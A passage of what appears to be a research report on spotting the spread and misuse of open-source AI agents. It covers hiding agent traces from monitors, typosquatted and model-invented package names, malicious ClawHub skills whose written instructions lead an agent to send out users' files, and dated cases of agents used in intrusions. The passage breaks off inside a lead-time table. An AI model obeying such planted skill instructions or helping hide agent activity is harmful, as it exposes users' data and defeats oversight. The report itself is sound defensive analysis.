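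Code alone worked poorly in Ghaleb's own test, with an F1 of 0.65. Agents seem to differ from people more in how they describe a change than in the code they write. Descriptions are easy for a monitor to collect, but a user can change their style by giving the agent a sentence of instructions.

### Which agents the traces belong to

Most of the visible agent activity comes from commercial products. Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for each trace in October 2025, and the counts in their table add up to about 9.2 million matches. Codex has 4.4 million, Claude Code 3 million, Copilot 626,000 and Cursor 572,000. Five well-known open-source agents (Aider, OpenHands, Cline, Roo Code and OpenCode) together have about 226,000, or 2.5 percent of the total. These counts are rough because one pull request can match both a branch rule and a label rule.

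Codex is hard to classify. OpenAI publishes the code of the command-line version, but nearly all the matches are branches and labels on pull requests, which probably come mostly from the version that runs on OpenAI's servers.

The commit counts include almost no Codex work, and open-source agents have a somewhat larger share in them. In Khosravani and Mockus's October 2025 figures, Aider, OpenHands and Roo Code made about 218,000 of 2.9 million agent commits, or 7 percent.

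Adoption figures such as 22 percent therefore mainly measure the use of products whose makers can see how customers use them and can close an account. Nobody can do either with an open-source agent running an open-weight model on the user's own computer. The true share of open-source agents may be larger than 2.5 or 7 percent, since anyone can delete the signature from their code, but these studies can't show how much larger.

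Commercial agents still affect the spread of open-source tools, because developers use them to write those tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein reports that the share of new MCP servers built with AI help rose from 6 to 62 percent. The 62 percent figure is far above the GitHub average, but MCP developers are an unusual group. Robbes and colleagues also found some of the highest adoption rates, between 35 and 80 percent, in projects with topics such as "agent" and "mcp".

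If an agent can write a server in an afternoon, a jump in new servers is weaker evidence of demand than it used to be. Someone who wants a harmful tool can also have one sooner, so an alarm triggered by the tool's appearance in public could give less warning.

### Switching the traces off

Hiding an agent's work takes little effort. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its commit signatures, and Codex users can change the branch prefix. Robbes and colleagues also found developers who told the agent in its instruction file never to sign a commit, and one project with an automatic script that removed Codex's labels. Other developers let the agent write the code and then commit it themselves.

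Some of this is project policy. Among the projects in Zarzycki's census with instructions about commit messages, 7.5 percent forbid crediting an AI, about twice as many as require it. For pull requests, more projects require disclosure (5.8 percent) than forbid it (1.9 percent). A project may therefore disclose its use of agents in one place and hide it in the other, so both are worth checking.

Hiding an agent's files can also leave a trace. Git, the program that records a repository's history, reads a file called .gitignore, which lists files to leave out. In the first version of their study, Robbes and colleagues found 1,934 projects that had no visible agent files but named some in .gitignore. A criminal who knows about the method can avoid leaving this trace too, so a lack of traces doesn't show that nobody is using an agent.

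Changes in the tools can also look like changes in use. Of the projects that adopted agent instructions between January and August 2025, 74 percent started with CLAUDE.md. Among those that have adopted them since May 2026, only 17 percent did, and most now start with AGENTS.md, which Claude Code has supported since September. A monitor that counted only new CLAUDE.md files would show a decline in Claude Code use even if developers were using it as much as before. To avoid this, it could save the dated files and commit records and apply each new detection rule to the old data as well.

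## Impostor packages and malicious add-ons

Impostor packages are one of the few kinds of misuse with a dated public record, at least until a registry deletes them. Criminals who attack the users of agents have to publish something for their victims to install, whereas criminals who use agents can often avoid leaving traces in public code.

### How an impostor reaches its victims

Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name that people easily mistake for a popular one. Suppose someone wants Mara's datefix but types "datefxi". Normally the installer reports an error. If an attacker has published a package under that name, the installer downloads it and may run the attacker's code before the user notices the mistake. A developer who lists the wrong name as a dependency passes the attacker's package on to everyone who installs her software.

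In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested how often people install impostor packages. He uploaded more than 200 harmless packages with misleading names to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry, and each one reported back to him when it ran. Over several months he received reports from 17,289 network addresses. On at least 43.6 percent of them, the package ran with administrator rights, so a real attacker could have taken over the whole machine. Some of the addresses were probably build servers, which are also useful to attackers.

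*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), by Marc Ohm and colleagues, contains 174 malicious packages used in real attacks from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 61 percent relied on typosquatting. The average package had been available for 209 days. In 2021 Ruian Duan and colleagues published a scan of more than a million packages in the same three registries. They reported 339 previously unknown malicious packages, and the registries removed 278 of them. Three had more than 100,000 downloads each.

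Registries now react much faster. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day (PyPI, 2025). But these times start when someone reports a package, while Ohm's 209 days start when the attacker publishes it, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

### From a suspicious name to a verdict

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that a security company runs on six registries. It compares names, checks popularity and then examines each package's metadata, such as its description and list of maintainers. Human analysts make the final decision. For example, the detector can compare lodash, a very popular JavaScript library, with loadsh, a real npm package whose name has two letters swapped.

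1. Compare the spelling. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Changing "da" to "ad" takes two substitutions, so the distance is 2. (A variant of the measure counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one step, which makes it 1.) ConfuGuard flags names at a distance of 2 or less.
2. Consider popularity. An attacker gains little by imitating a package that nobody wants, so for npm the detector mainly protects packages with at least 5,000 downloads a week, which includes lodash. This also saves a lot of work. The 1.8 million names on npm in April 2022 form about 1.7 trillion pairs.
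3. Read the metadata. A different purpose, a shared maintainer or a long history of updates all make an impostor less likely. So does a large difference in the length of the names, but lodash and loadsh both have six letters.
4. Inspect the code. An analyst or a malware scanner checks whether the package reads passwords, contacts an unfamiliar server or downloads another program.

Loadsh passes the last step. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) reports that the package contains no malicious code and that somebody registered it to stop anyone else from using the name. However, this verdict applies only to the version the analyst read. Of 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names, 32 (13.3 percent) received their malicious code five days or more after they first appeared.

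Misspelling is only one way to confuse people. Neupane and colleagues sorted 1,232 documented attacks into 13 kinds. The table shows six examples, with the edit distance added.

| Change | Real package | Lookalike | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking letter | django | diango | 1 |
| Different local spelling | colorama | colourama | 1 |
| Swapped letters | express | experss | 2 |
| Similar meaning | bz2file | bzip | 4 |
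| Added prefix | dateutil | python3-dateutil | 8 |
| Reordered words | python-nmap | nmap-python | 10 |

A limit of 2 would miss the last three. Raising it to 10 would catch them but also match nearly every short name with every other. ConfuGuard therefore also converts names into vectors, much as Wu's team did with the text of MCP servers, so that names made of similar parts are close together.

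In a test on known attacks, edit distance alone found 80 percent and the vectors found 90 percent. The 80 percent probably overstates how well edit distance works, because 722 of Neupane's attacks came from one campaign that only changed hyphens and similar marks. By contrast, *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks*, a study by Sonatype, which sells protection against such packages, found misspelled names in only 9 percent of its 4,309 malicious packages. The rest looked like plausible companions to a known package, most often with an extra ending such as "plugin" or "config".

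### Why a 1 percent error rate floods the reviewers

Suppose a registry has 600,000 packages, about the size of PyPI in January 2025, and 600 of them are impostors. A detector catches 90 percent of the impostors and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else:

- correct alarms: 600 × 0.90 = 540
- false alarms: 599,400 × 0.01 = 5,994
- precision: 540 ÷ 6,534 = 8 percent

At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 27 working weeks to check all the alarms, and 11 of every 12 would be false. *typosquatting in package managers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent for SpellBound, the detector by Taylor and colleagues. That rate would still produce almost 3,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent.

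The work also never ends, because any update can make a harmless package malicious. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce about 107 false alarms a day. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *pypi exabyte year one person safety team* reports that PyPI has one full-time safety employee, who works with a few volunteers and outside reporters.

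ConfuGuard's results in live use fit this arithmetic. In the first three months, the company recorded 301 alarms as real threats and 1,260 as false, a precision of 19 percent. Only 63 of the 301 packages contained malware, while 230 looked like impostors that hadn't yet done anything harmful. The true precision may be higher, since some of the 1,260 were suspicious packages that the analysts never reviewed. Another 37,266 alarms were still awaiting review. One false alarm concerned a package belonging to a customer of the company, who felt the alarm had harmed their reputation.

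Jiang and colleagues report that reading the metadata cut false positives from 77 to 13 percent, but the two percentages measure different things. The 77 percent is the share of alarms that were false, since 464 of 601 packages with suspicious names were harmless. After the metadata check, 72 harmless packages and 80 suspected impostors still set off an alarm, so the comparable figure is 72 out of 152, or 47 percent. A later version of *ConfuGuard* reports that false positives fell from 80 to 28 percent and lists 630 confirmed attacks.

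### How many malicious packages there are

Published totals of malicious packages depend heavily on what each count includes. Sonatype (2026) found 21,764 malicious packages in the first quarter of 2026, which brought its total since 2017 to 1,346,867. Three months later, Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) put the total above 1.8 million. The increase of more than 450,000 was about twenty times the previous quarter's and roughly equal to the increase for all of 2025.

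The danger to developers did not necessarily grow twentyfold along with the number of packages. npm accounted for 96.6 percent of the second quarter's packages, and trojans (malware disguised as useful software) and large-scale abuse of the registry drove the volume. A single account can produce this kind of volume, as in 2025, when one published more than 150,000 packages within days, according to SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025*.

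Amazon and Sonatype report very different counts of malicious packages. By 13 May 2026, AWS's *security research* page listed 188,538 on npm and only 12 on PyPI over the programme's lifetime. Sonatype recorded 2,155 PyPI packages that steal passwords and other secrets in the second quarter alone. A gap this large must come mostly from where each company looks and what it counts. To measure a trend, a monitor should keep to one source and count campaigns or publishers as well as packages.

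### Names that language models invent

Language models are a new source of wrong package names because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package on a model's recommendation.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. Newer models probably invent fewer, but it is more worrying that the names recur. When the researchers repeated 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43 percent of the invented names came back every time, making them predictable enough for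 an attacker to find them worth registering.

The best-known case is a demonstration by the security researcher Bar Lanyado. He noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist, and uploaded an empty package under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Background downloads, which npm estimates at 50 a day, would account for at most 4,500 of these, so people or their build servers were very probably following the models' recommendations. Nobody was harmed, but a criminal could have reached the same users with a malicious package.

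Edit distance is little help in catching these packages, because only about 13 percent of the invented names in Spracklen's study were within two edits of a real one. A registry could instead ask popular models for package recommendations, keep a list of the names they invent, and scrutinize anyone who registers one. Coding agents make this more urgent because they can install a package before a person reads its name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports a related finding by Sonatype that agents also recommend nonexistent versions of real packages.

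### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is a public store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In early 2026 attackers uploaded malicious skills to it. The security company Koi published the original audit, *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Koi examined all 2,857 skills in the store, found 341 malicious ones, and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. A typical malicious skill had a professional-looking description and told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

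An impostor package needs its code to run, but a skill can do harm through written instructions that the agent or its user follows. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that required a "backup" after each edit. The instruction looks routine, as does a script that uploads a file, and only someone who read both would notice that the skill was sending the user's presentations to a stranger.

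Published estimates of the malicious share range from about 1 to 20 percent:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Malicious | Skills examined or listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | about 5,900 (implied) | "roughly 20%" |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | over 10,700 | 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |

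The share of malicious skills fell from 11.9 to 0.9 percent mostly because the store grew. It had 23 times as many skills in April as in Koi's first audit, while the number of malicious ones less than doubled, so the fall doesn't show that attackers had given up.

The 20 percent figure is the weakest. *SkillGate* (2026) gives it with a count of 1,184 malicious packages, which implies that the store had about 5,900 skills. This is plausible because *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) puts the store at more than 5,700. The count of malicious packages comes from Antiy CERT, a security team, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) dates it to 5 February.

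But Koi found only 824 malicious skills eleven days later, in a store almost twice the size. Antiy's count may have been higher because it included skills that ClawHub had already removed. In that case, the 20 percent is the number of malicious skills ever published divided by the number of skills in the store at the time. In the extreme case, where none of the 1,184 were still among the 5,700, malicious skills would make up 17 percent of all skills ever published. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* also gives about 17 percent for the first week of February, but only for the skills the company analysed, which may not have been the whole store.

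The number of skills counted as unsafe depends on the definition as well as the date. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another directory. Of these, 1,467 (37 percent) had at least one security issue, 534 (13 percent) had a critical one, and 76 (1.9 percent) carried a malicious payload. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, also found that 1.9 percent of the skills it examined were likely malicious (49 of 2,556).

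That is far below Koi's 11.9 percent for a store of about the same size. The audits may have examined the store at different times, because removing the main campaign's 335 skills from Koi's 2,857 leaves 2,522, close to the 2,556 in *ClawdPwned*. The abstract of *ClawdPwned* also reports that 92.4 percent of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so the researchers must have used a wider definition for that figure.

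Automatic scanners don't reliably identify malicious skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skills. More than 80 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and all three agreed on 0.69 percent. Zhao and colleagues' own scanner had a precision of 80 percent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills. Across all of ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 of them as malicious by running and reading them, so its precision fell to 25 percent.

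The best-supported estimates of the share of skills that were malicious are about 12 percent at the start of February and about 1 percent in April, because Koi published the name of every skill on its first list and Zhao and colleagues reviewed each candidate by hand. Even these shares mostly reflect the activity of a few people. Two accounts published 88 percent of the malicious skills in the April data, and the remaining 75 make up 0.1 percent of the store. Koi's first audit found only 6 malicious skills, or 0.2 percent, outside the main campaign it identified.

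### Whether impostors come before popularity or after it

Attackers choose names they expect people to search for, so a new group of impostors might be an earlier sign that an agent is becoming popular than its stars and downloads.

The ClawHub dates don't support this, because the attackers seem to have arrived after the agent became popular, though within days. The timeline in OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* starts on 27 January 2026, with a fake trading bot. By 29 January there were at least 14 malicious skills, and Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes them as an attempt to exploit the agent's sudden popularity.

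The order is uncertain because the first skill in the timeline was already at version 1.0.1, so an earlier version may have existed. To measure the delay, a researcher would need OpenClaw's daily star counts for January, which should be in the public archive that He and colleagues searched for fake stars.

The delay was much longer for older software. Sonatype found no malicious packages imitating Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, in the second quarter of 2024, and 88 in the last quarter of 2025. Developers had been using Tailwind for years by then.

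The evidence is also biased toward popular agents. Detectors such as ConfuGuard look for imitations of packages that are already popular, and security companies audit stores that are already in the news. Researchers would therefore rarely find an impostor that appeared before the agent became popular, even if such impostors were common. Testing the idea properly would mean searching for lookalikes of every new agent from its first day and accepting many false alarms.

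Impostors may reflect where there is money to steal more than where the users are. Of the 341 skills in Koi's first audit, 111 posed as cryptocurrency tools and 34 as bots for a betting market. Fewer than 30 imitated ClawHub's name. Attackers also don't need to be confident that a tool will succeed, since publishing takes almost no effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

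That rule might give a monitor slightly more notice. If it already applied in January, whoever uploaded the first skill on the 27th had an account by the 20th. A monitor would have reason to look closer if several new accounts published similar skills as soon as the rule allowed, although an attacker could avoid this pattern by using old accounts.

For now, impostor packages are best used to confirm other signals. If an agent's stars rise sharply and lookalikes of its add-ons appear the same week, at least one attacker also believes the users are real. But that attacker may have relied on the same star count. Malicious skills can also distort the other signals, as when the ClawHub attackers inflated their skills' downloads and ratings to make them appear above legitimate ones.

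### What disappears when a registry cleans up

Removing a malicious package protects users but also removes evidence. When Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub's public records on 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills they had found were still there. Someone who first looked at the store that day would have seen hardly any sign of the campaign.

Deleted packages also make detectors harder to test. Jiang and colleagues could find metadata for only 443 of 1,239 known attacks. In some cases, npm had replaced the malicious package with a harmless placeholder under its own account. ConfuGuard then marked the package as safe because it treats npm as a trusted maintainer.

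Douglas, in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, describes the Open Source Security Foundation's public collection of reports on malicious packages across registries. A report is not always enough to reconstruct what a package did or how quickly it spread, so a monitor should also save the skills and packages themselves, in storage where nothing can run them. It should record when each one appeared and when the registry removed it, because the time between the two dates is how long users were exposed.

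## From public release to misuse: dated cases

Public code can give early warning of misuse only if other people take up a tool before criminals do much harm with it. Checking this requires knowing when the developer released the tool, when interest in it became visible, and when someone first misused it. Before there were agents, researchers studied how malware, attack tools and deepfake models spread through public files. Since 2025, security companies have published enough about a few open-source agents to reconstruct parts of the sequence from release to misuse.

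### Malware, attack tools and deepfake models

Many people publish malware openly. *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) searched GitHub for 137 keywords, such as "ransomware" and the names of well-known malicious programs. The team repeated each search in seven sort orders to get past the limit of 1,000 results, and collected 97,375 repositories. Three computer scientists labelled samples by hand, and all three gave the same label to 2,013 repositories. The team used these to train and test a program that recognises malware from a repository's text and file names, with a precision of 89 percent and a recall of 86 percent. The program classified 7,504 repositories in the whole collection as malware.

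The number of new malware repositories on GitHub rose from 117 in 2010 to 620 in 2014 and 2,166 in 2018. That is growth of about five times in the first four years and three and a half times in the next four, although the paper's abstract describes it as tenfold every four years. GitHub also grew a great deal in those years, so malware may not have become a larger share of it.

The total number of malware repositories is less certain than the trend. In a random sample of 1,000 repositories from the collection, the judges agreed on 879, and 313 of those 879 were malware. Even if none of the other 121 were malware, the collection should contain about 30,000 malware repositories, four times as many as the program found. The program may have skipped repositories with too little text to judge.

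Rokon and colleagues learned more about who publishes malware than about who uses it. They found 18 malware authors whose usernames also appear on security forums, where one of them advertised his keylogger, a program that records what people type. Such authors seem to want a reputation, which would explain why they publish. Few people visibly responded to the repositories, three quarters of which had fewer than 3 stars. The one with the most stars, 4,851, was theZoo, a malware collection that its creator made for researchers, so a monitor that sorted these repositories by stars would have put a resource for defenders at the top.

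Starting from the attacks is a better way to find out who uses published attack tools. In *VB2020* (Litvak, 2020), Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer describes a map of the criminal and state groups that had reused public "offensive security tools". Security researchers publish these programs for breaking into computers so that defenders can study them and test their own systems. According to Virus Bulletin's *The OST map*, Litvak's team compiled each tool with many settings, recorded the resulting patterns of machine code, and searched for them in millions of malware samples.

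The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that the team checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, which makes 109 in total. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129, and neither article explains the difference.

Litvak found attackers of every skill level using public tools. The least skilled groups pasted in code they hardly understood and forgot to remove telltale text. More capable criminals adapted the code to their needs. The most skilled groups, often working for governments, built public tools into their own. One of them, Turla, gained some anonymity by using a tool that was available to anyone. So releasing a tool helps even attackers who could have written it themselves.

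Attackers did not adopt every public tool, though. They mostly ignored public tools for stealing passwords because criminal forums offered better ones. They also rarely used tools that required deep understanding to operate, even powerful ones. Litvak advised researchers to make their tools more complicated to deter criminals. An agent that operates complicated tools for its user could undo that protection.

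The map records that a group used a tool, but not how long after the tool's release the group began using it. Litvak also started from leading projects, so the map can't show what share of all published tools criminals adopt.

The third study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), has better dates. It counted downloadable models for making realistic images of particular people. Most were small add-ons to an open-weight image model. According to tutorials and model descriptions, making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads between them.

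The first deepfake add-ons appeared on Civitai in November 2022, the month the site opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open-weight image model called Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. People were therefore adapting Flux for deepfakes within weeks of its release, and by December 44 percent of the Flux add-ons on the site were for deepfakes. If a monitor had waited 90 days to see whether interest in Flux lasted, the misuse would already have been routine by the end of the wait.

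The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts uploaded only one model, and one account uploaded 975. In a smaller set that the researchers labelled by hand, 96 percent of the deepfake models depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A deepfake model's purpose is easier to identify than an agent's. A file named after an actress and tagged "sexy" leaves little doubt about its purpose, whereas an agent that tests networks has the same code whether a security team or a thief runs it. But the use of deepfake models is just as hard to track, because people generate the images on their own computers. Hawkins and colleagues could therefore count downloads but not images or victims.

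### Villager: many downloads and no reported attack

Villager is an agent for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A user called stupidfish001 uploaded it to PyPI in late July 2025. When the security company Straiker reported on it about two months later, it had nearly 11,000 downloads, according to the news site The Hacker News.

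Villager was downloaded about 11,000 times in two months, or about 180 times a day. Subtracting 50 background downloads a day, or 3,000 in total, leaves about 8,000. That is far more than the median new Python package had in Shen and Sood's sample, so somebody was very probably installing Villager on purpose.

The number of people behind those 8,000 downloads is much harder to judge. If each person downloaded the package once, there were 8,000. If a typical user installed it on two machines and fetched three versions on each, there were about 1,300. But four teams whose build servers each installed it 40 times a day would account for more than 8,000 downloads. A few hundred to a couple of thousand users seems a fair guess, and some of them were presumably security researchers who wanted to know what it was. PyPI's log could narrow the range, since downloads by mirrors and scanners cluster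 around new releases, while downloads by users are spread over ordinary days.

A monitor might have found Villager without the download count, because Villager builds on LangChain and Pydantic AI. If its developer declared those dependencies, Villager would have appeared in the dependency graph on the day of the upload. LangChain has far too many dependents for anyone to read through, but a program could search Pydantic AI's few thousand for security tools.

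Straiker warned of a "realistic risk" that Villager would follow Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool that criminals adopted widely, but its report described no attack that used Villager. Straiker's best evidence concerned Villager's maker, Cyberspike. An earlier Cyberspike product contained parts of a known program for spying on people through their computers, with functions such as logging keystrokes and watching through the webcam. That is a good reason to distrust Cyberspike, but it doesn't show how the people who downloaded Villager used it.

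With a six-month limit, an alarm about Villager in September 2025 would count as false unless someone reported a crime committed with it by March 2026.

### HexStrike AI: from forum posts to observed use

HexStrike AI lets a language model operate more than 150 security tools. Most are ordinary programs, such as scanners, though Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) described them as 150 "specialised AI agents". The company reported in September 2025 that within hours of the release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike AI against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment many companies use to give staff access to their networks.

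ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the announcement of those flaws to 26 August. Check Point's statement is from 3 September, so the talk began within eight days of the announcement.

The release date is less clear. If people were discussing the flaws within hours of the release, HexStrike AI must have come out no earlier than about 26 August. But "release" could also mean a new version of an older project. The commit history would normally show which.

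The evidence of misuse in September was thin. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that Check Point's director of solution engineering had posted screenshots of forum posts by alleged attackers. Check Point made clear that the claim that HexStrike AI cut the time for an attack from days to under 10 minutes also came from attackers. People on these forums may exaggerate to sell something or to impress others.

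The claims became firmer as they spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* opened by reporting that attackers were already abusing the tool, but then described only forum talk. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that describes the attacks as "resulting in real-world security breaches". Anyone who tested an alarm against the database would record a confirmed attack on 3 September, although the evidence was some screenshots.

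Firmer evidence came months later. Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, citing an analysis dated 21 February 2026, lists HexStrike AI among the tools that one attacker used in December 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, dated 11 May 2026, also includes HexStrike AI. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google reported that the tools HexStrike AI, OpenClaw and Strix were being used to scout targets and probe them for weaknesses. In one case, a China-linked group used agentic tools to probe a Japanese technology company.

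On this evidence, the forum posts appeared about three months before real use, though they were poor proof of it at the time. Probing a company for weaknesses is also much less serious than the breaches in the database entry.

### OpenClaw: a surge that everyone could see

OpenClaw was made as a general-purpose assistant, not for attacks. It can read messages, run commands and operate other programs. Its developer released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It attracted fairly little notice until late January 2026, when its GitHub star count passed 100,000 within days. Anyone who recorded star counts daily could have seen this as it happened.

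In this case there was also evidence that people were running the agent. OpenClaw has a control panel that opens in a web browser. Normally only the user's own machine can reach it, but some people opened it to the whole internet. Companies that scan the internet find these panels by contacting millions of addresses and looking for a characteristic reply. Censys counted about 21,000 exposed installations at the end of January, and SecurityScorecard counted about 135,000 in the second week of February.

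Part of the difference is probably real growth, since the scans fell in the middle of the surge. The rest could come from the way each company counted:

- Some scans count what is reachable on one day, and others add up everything seen so far. Suppose 20,000 installations are exposed and a tenth of them change their internet address every day, as rented servers often do. A one-day scan finds 20,000. A running total reaches 38,000 after ten days, although nobody has installed anything new.
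- One installation can answer at several addresses or ports (numbered entry points on a machine). A company that counts each answer gets a higher total than one that counts machines.
- The project changed its name twice within a week, from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. A scan for one name misses installations that still show another.
- A loose search also picks up decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers, and pages that merely resemble the panel.

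An exposed panel isn't necessarily open, because it may still require a password. Neither count is close to the number of users, since scans miss careful users' installations. A series of scans by one company using one method would be most useful for monitoring, because it would show growth even if the totals were wrong.

By 27 January, criminals were uploading malicious skills to ClawHub to rob OpenClaw's users, so a star count gave almost no warning of these attacks. Their use of OpenClaw to scout other people's systems first appears in Google's report of 11 May, about 15 weeks after the surge. The Japanese case is the only specific one in SecurityBrief Asia's account, and it isn't clear that OpenClaw was involved.

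An alarm in January would therefore have come well before the second kind of misuse, but it would have helped little, because a bank or hospital can't tell from the sudden spread of a general-purpose agent what kind of attack to prepare for.

### CyberStrikeAI and the FortiGate attacks

CyberStrikeAI connects a language model to more than 100 security tools. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, follows it from its first commit on 8 November 2025. Its developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, shared it on 19 December with the Chinese security group Knownsec 404's Starlink Project, which promotes open-source security tools. Team Cymru then saw 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The first sighting came 73 days after the release. Team Cymru reported few servers around the release date rather than none,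 so somebody may have been running the tool earlier.

One of the 21 addresses belonged to an attacker. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. These firewalls control the traffic in and out of a company's network. Field Effect's *Low‑skill threat actor leverages AI in FortiGate intrusion activity* (2026) dates the AWS report to 20 February.

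Three findings tie CyberStrikeAI to these attacks:

1. AWS published an internet address that the attacker had used for scanning and break-ins.
2. Team Cymru's scans had found a service at that address that identified itself as CyberStrikeAI.
3. Team Cymru's traffic records showed the address communicating with FortiGate devices.

This is good evidence that the attacker was running CyberStrikeAI, but it doesn't show which program found the firewalls or tried the passwords. Team Cymru last saw the tool at that address on 30 January, so its sightings there span at most 11 days of the 39-day campaign.

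The Hacker News reported that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks", which is more than Team Cymru's evidence shows. AWS does not mention CyberStrikeAI. It reported that the attacker relied on at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and ran well-known open-source security programs.

CyberInsider describes a separate analysis of a server that the attacker had left open, with more than 1,400 files. The central program was ARXON, a custom MCP server that sent information about victims to Claude and DeepSeek and received attack plans back. The logs covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries, which doesn't contradict AWS's figure of 600 because targets were not necessarily broken into. Ampcus Cyber draws on the same analysis and adds that the attacker had used HexStrike AI in an earlier phase.

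In February, The Hacker News (2026) noted that Amazon had not disclosed the names of the AI services. Its later article cited Amazon as the source for the names Claude and DeepSeek, but they are not in the AWS report and probably came from the analysis of the open server.

These accounts can all be true. The attacker may well have tried several public agents and then built ARXON to suit the job, much as Litvak's more capable criminals adapted public code. Most of the 600 break-ins would probably have happened even if GitHub had deleted CyberStrikeAI in December. According to AWS, the attacker got into the firewalls with weak passwords, exploited no flaws in them, and mostly failed at anything beyond the easiest routes. AI plainly helped a person of modest skill to work on a large scale, but most of that help seems to have come from commercial services.

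Team Cymru called the 21 addresses a sharp increase in use and expected adoption to accelerate. However, 21 is a running total, and fewer servers were in use at any one time. The company last saw 10 of the addresses on or before 12 February and the other 11 in the final four days. Sixteen of the 21 were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, which fits a tool with Chinese documentation and a Chinese developer. Apart from the FortiGate attacker's, none of the addresses has a reported link to an attack, so the others may have belonged to professional testers or curious students.

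Team Cymru also predicted that Chinese state-backed groups would probably use the tool, because its developer had dealings with organisations that work with the Chinese security ministry. The first attacker known to have run it was a Russian-speaking thief, which suggests that a developer's connections are a poor guide to who will use public code.

The broader prediction of more misuse did come true. In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered the security company TrendAI's analysis of three campaigns, one of which used CyberStrikeAI against targets in Japan. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on recovering from intrusions by attackers who used ARTEX and similar agents.

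In November 2026, about a year after the first commit, the security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI because of the abuse. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that independent forks remain available. A warning that leads to a takedown a year after release therefore removes the copy that is easiest to monitor but not the forks.

### How much warning there was

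The table measures lead time from the first public signal to the first report that someone had misused the agent against other people's systems. It excludes attacks on the agents' own users.

| Agent | Released | First public signal | First reported misuse | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Late July 2025 | Nearly 11,000 downloads by September 2025 | None in Straiker's report | Not measurable |
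| HexStrike AI | By early September 2025 | Forum posts, reported 3 September 2025 | 21 February 2026 | 171 days |
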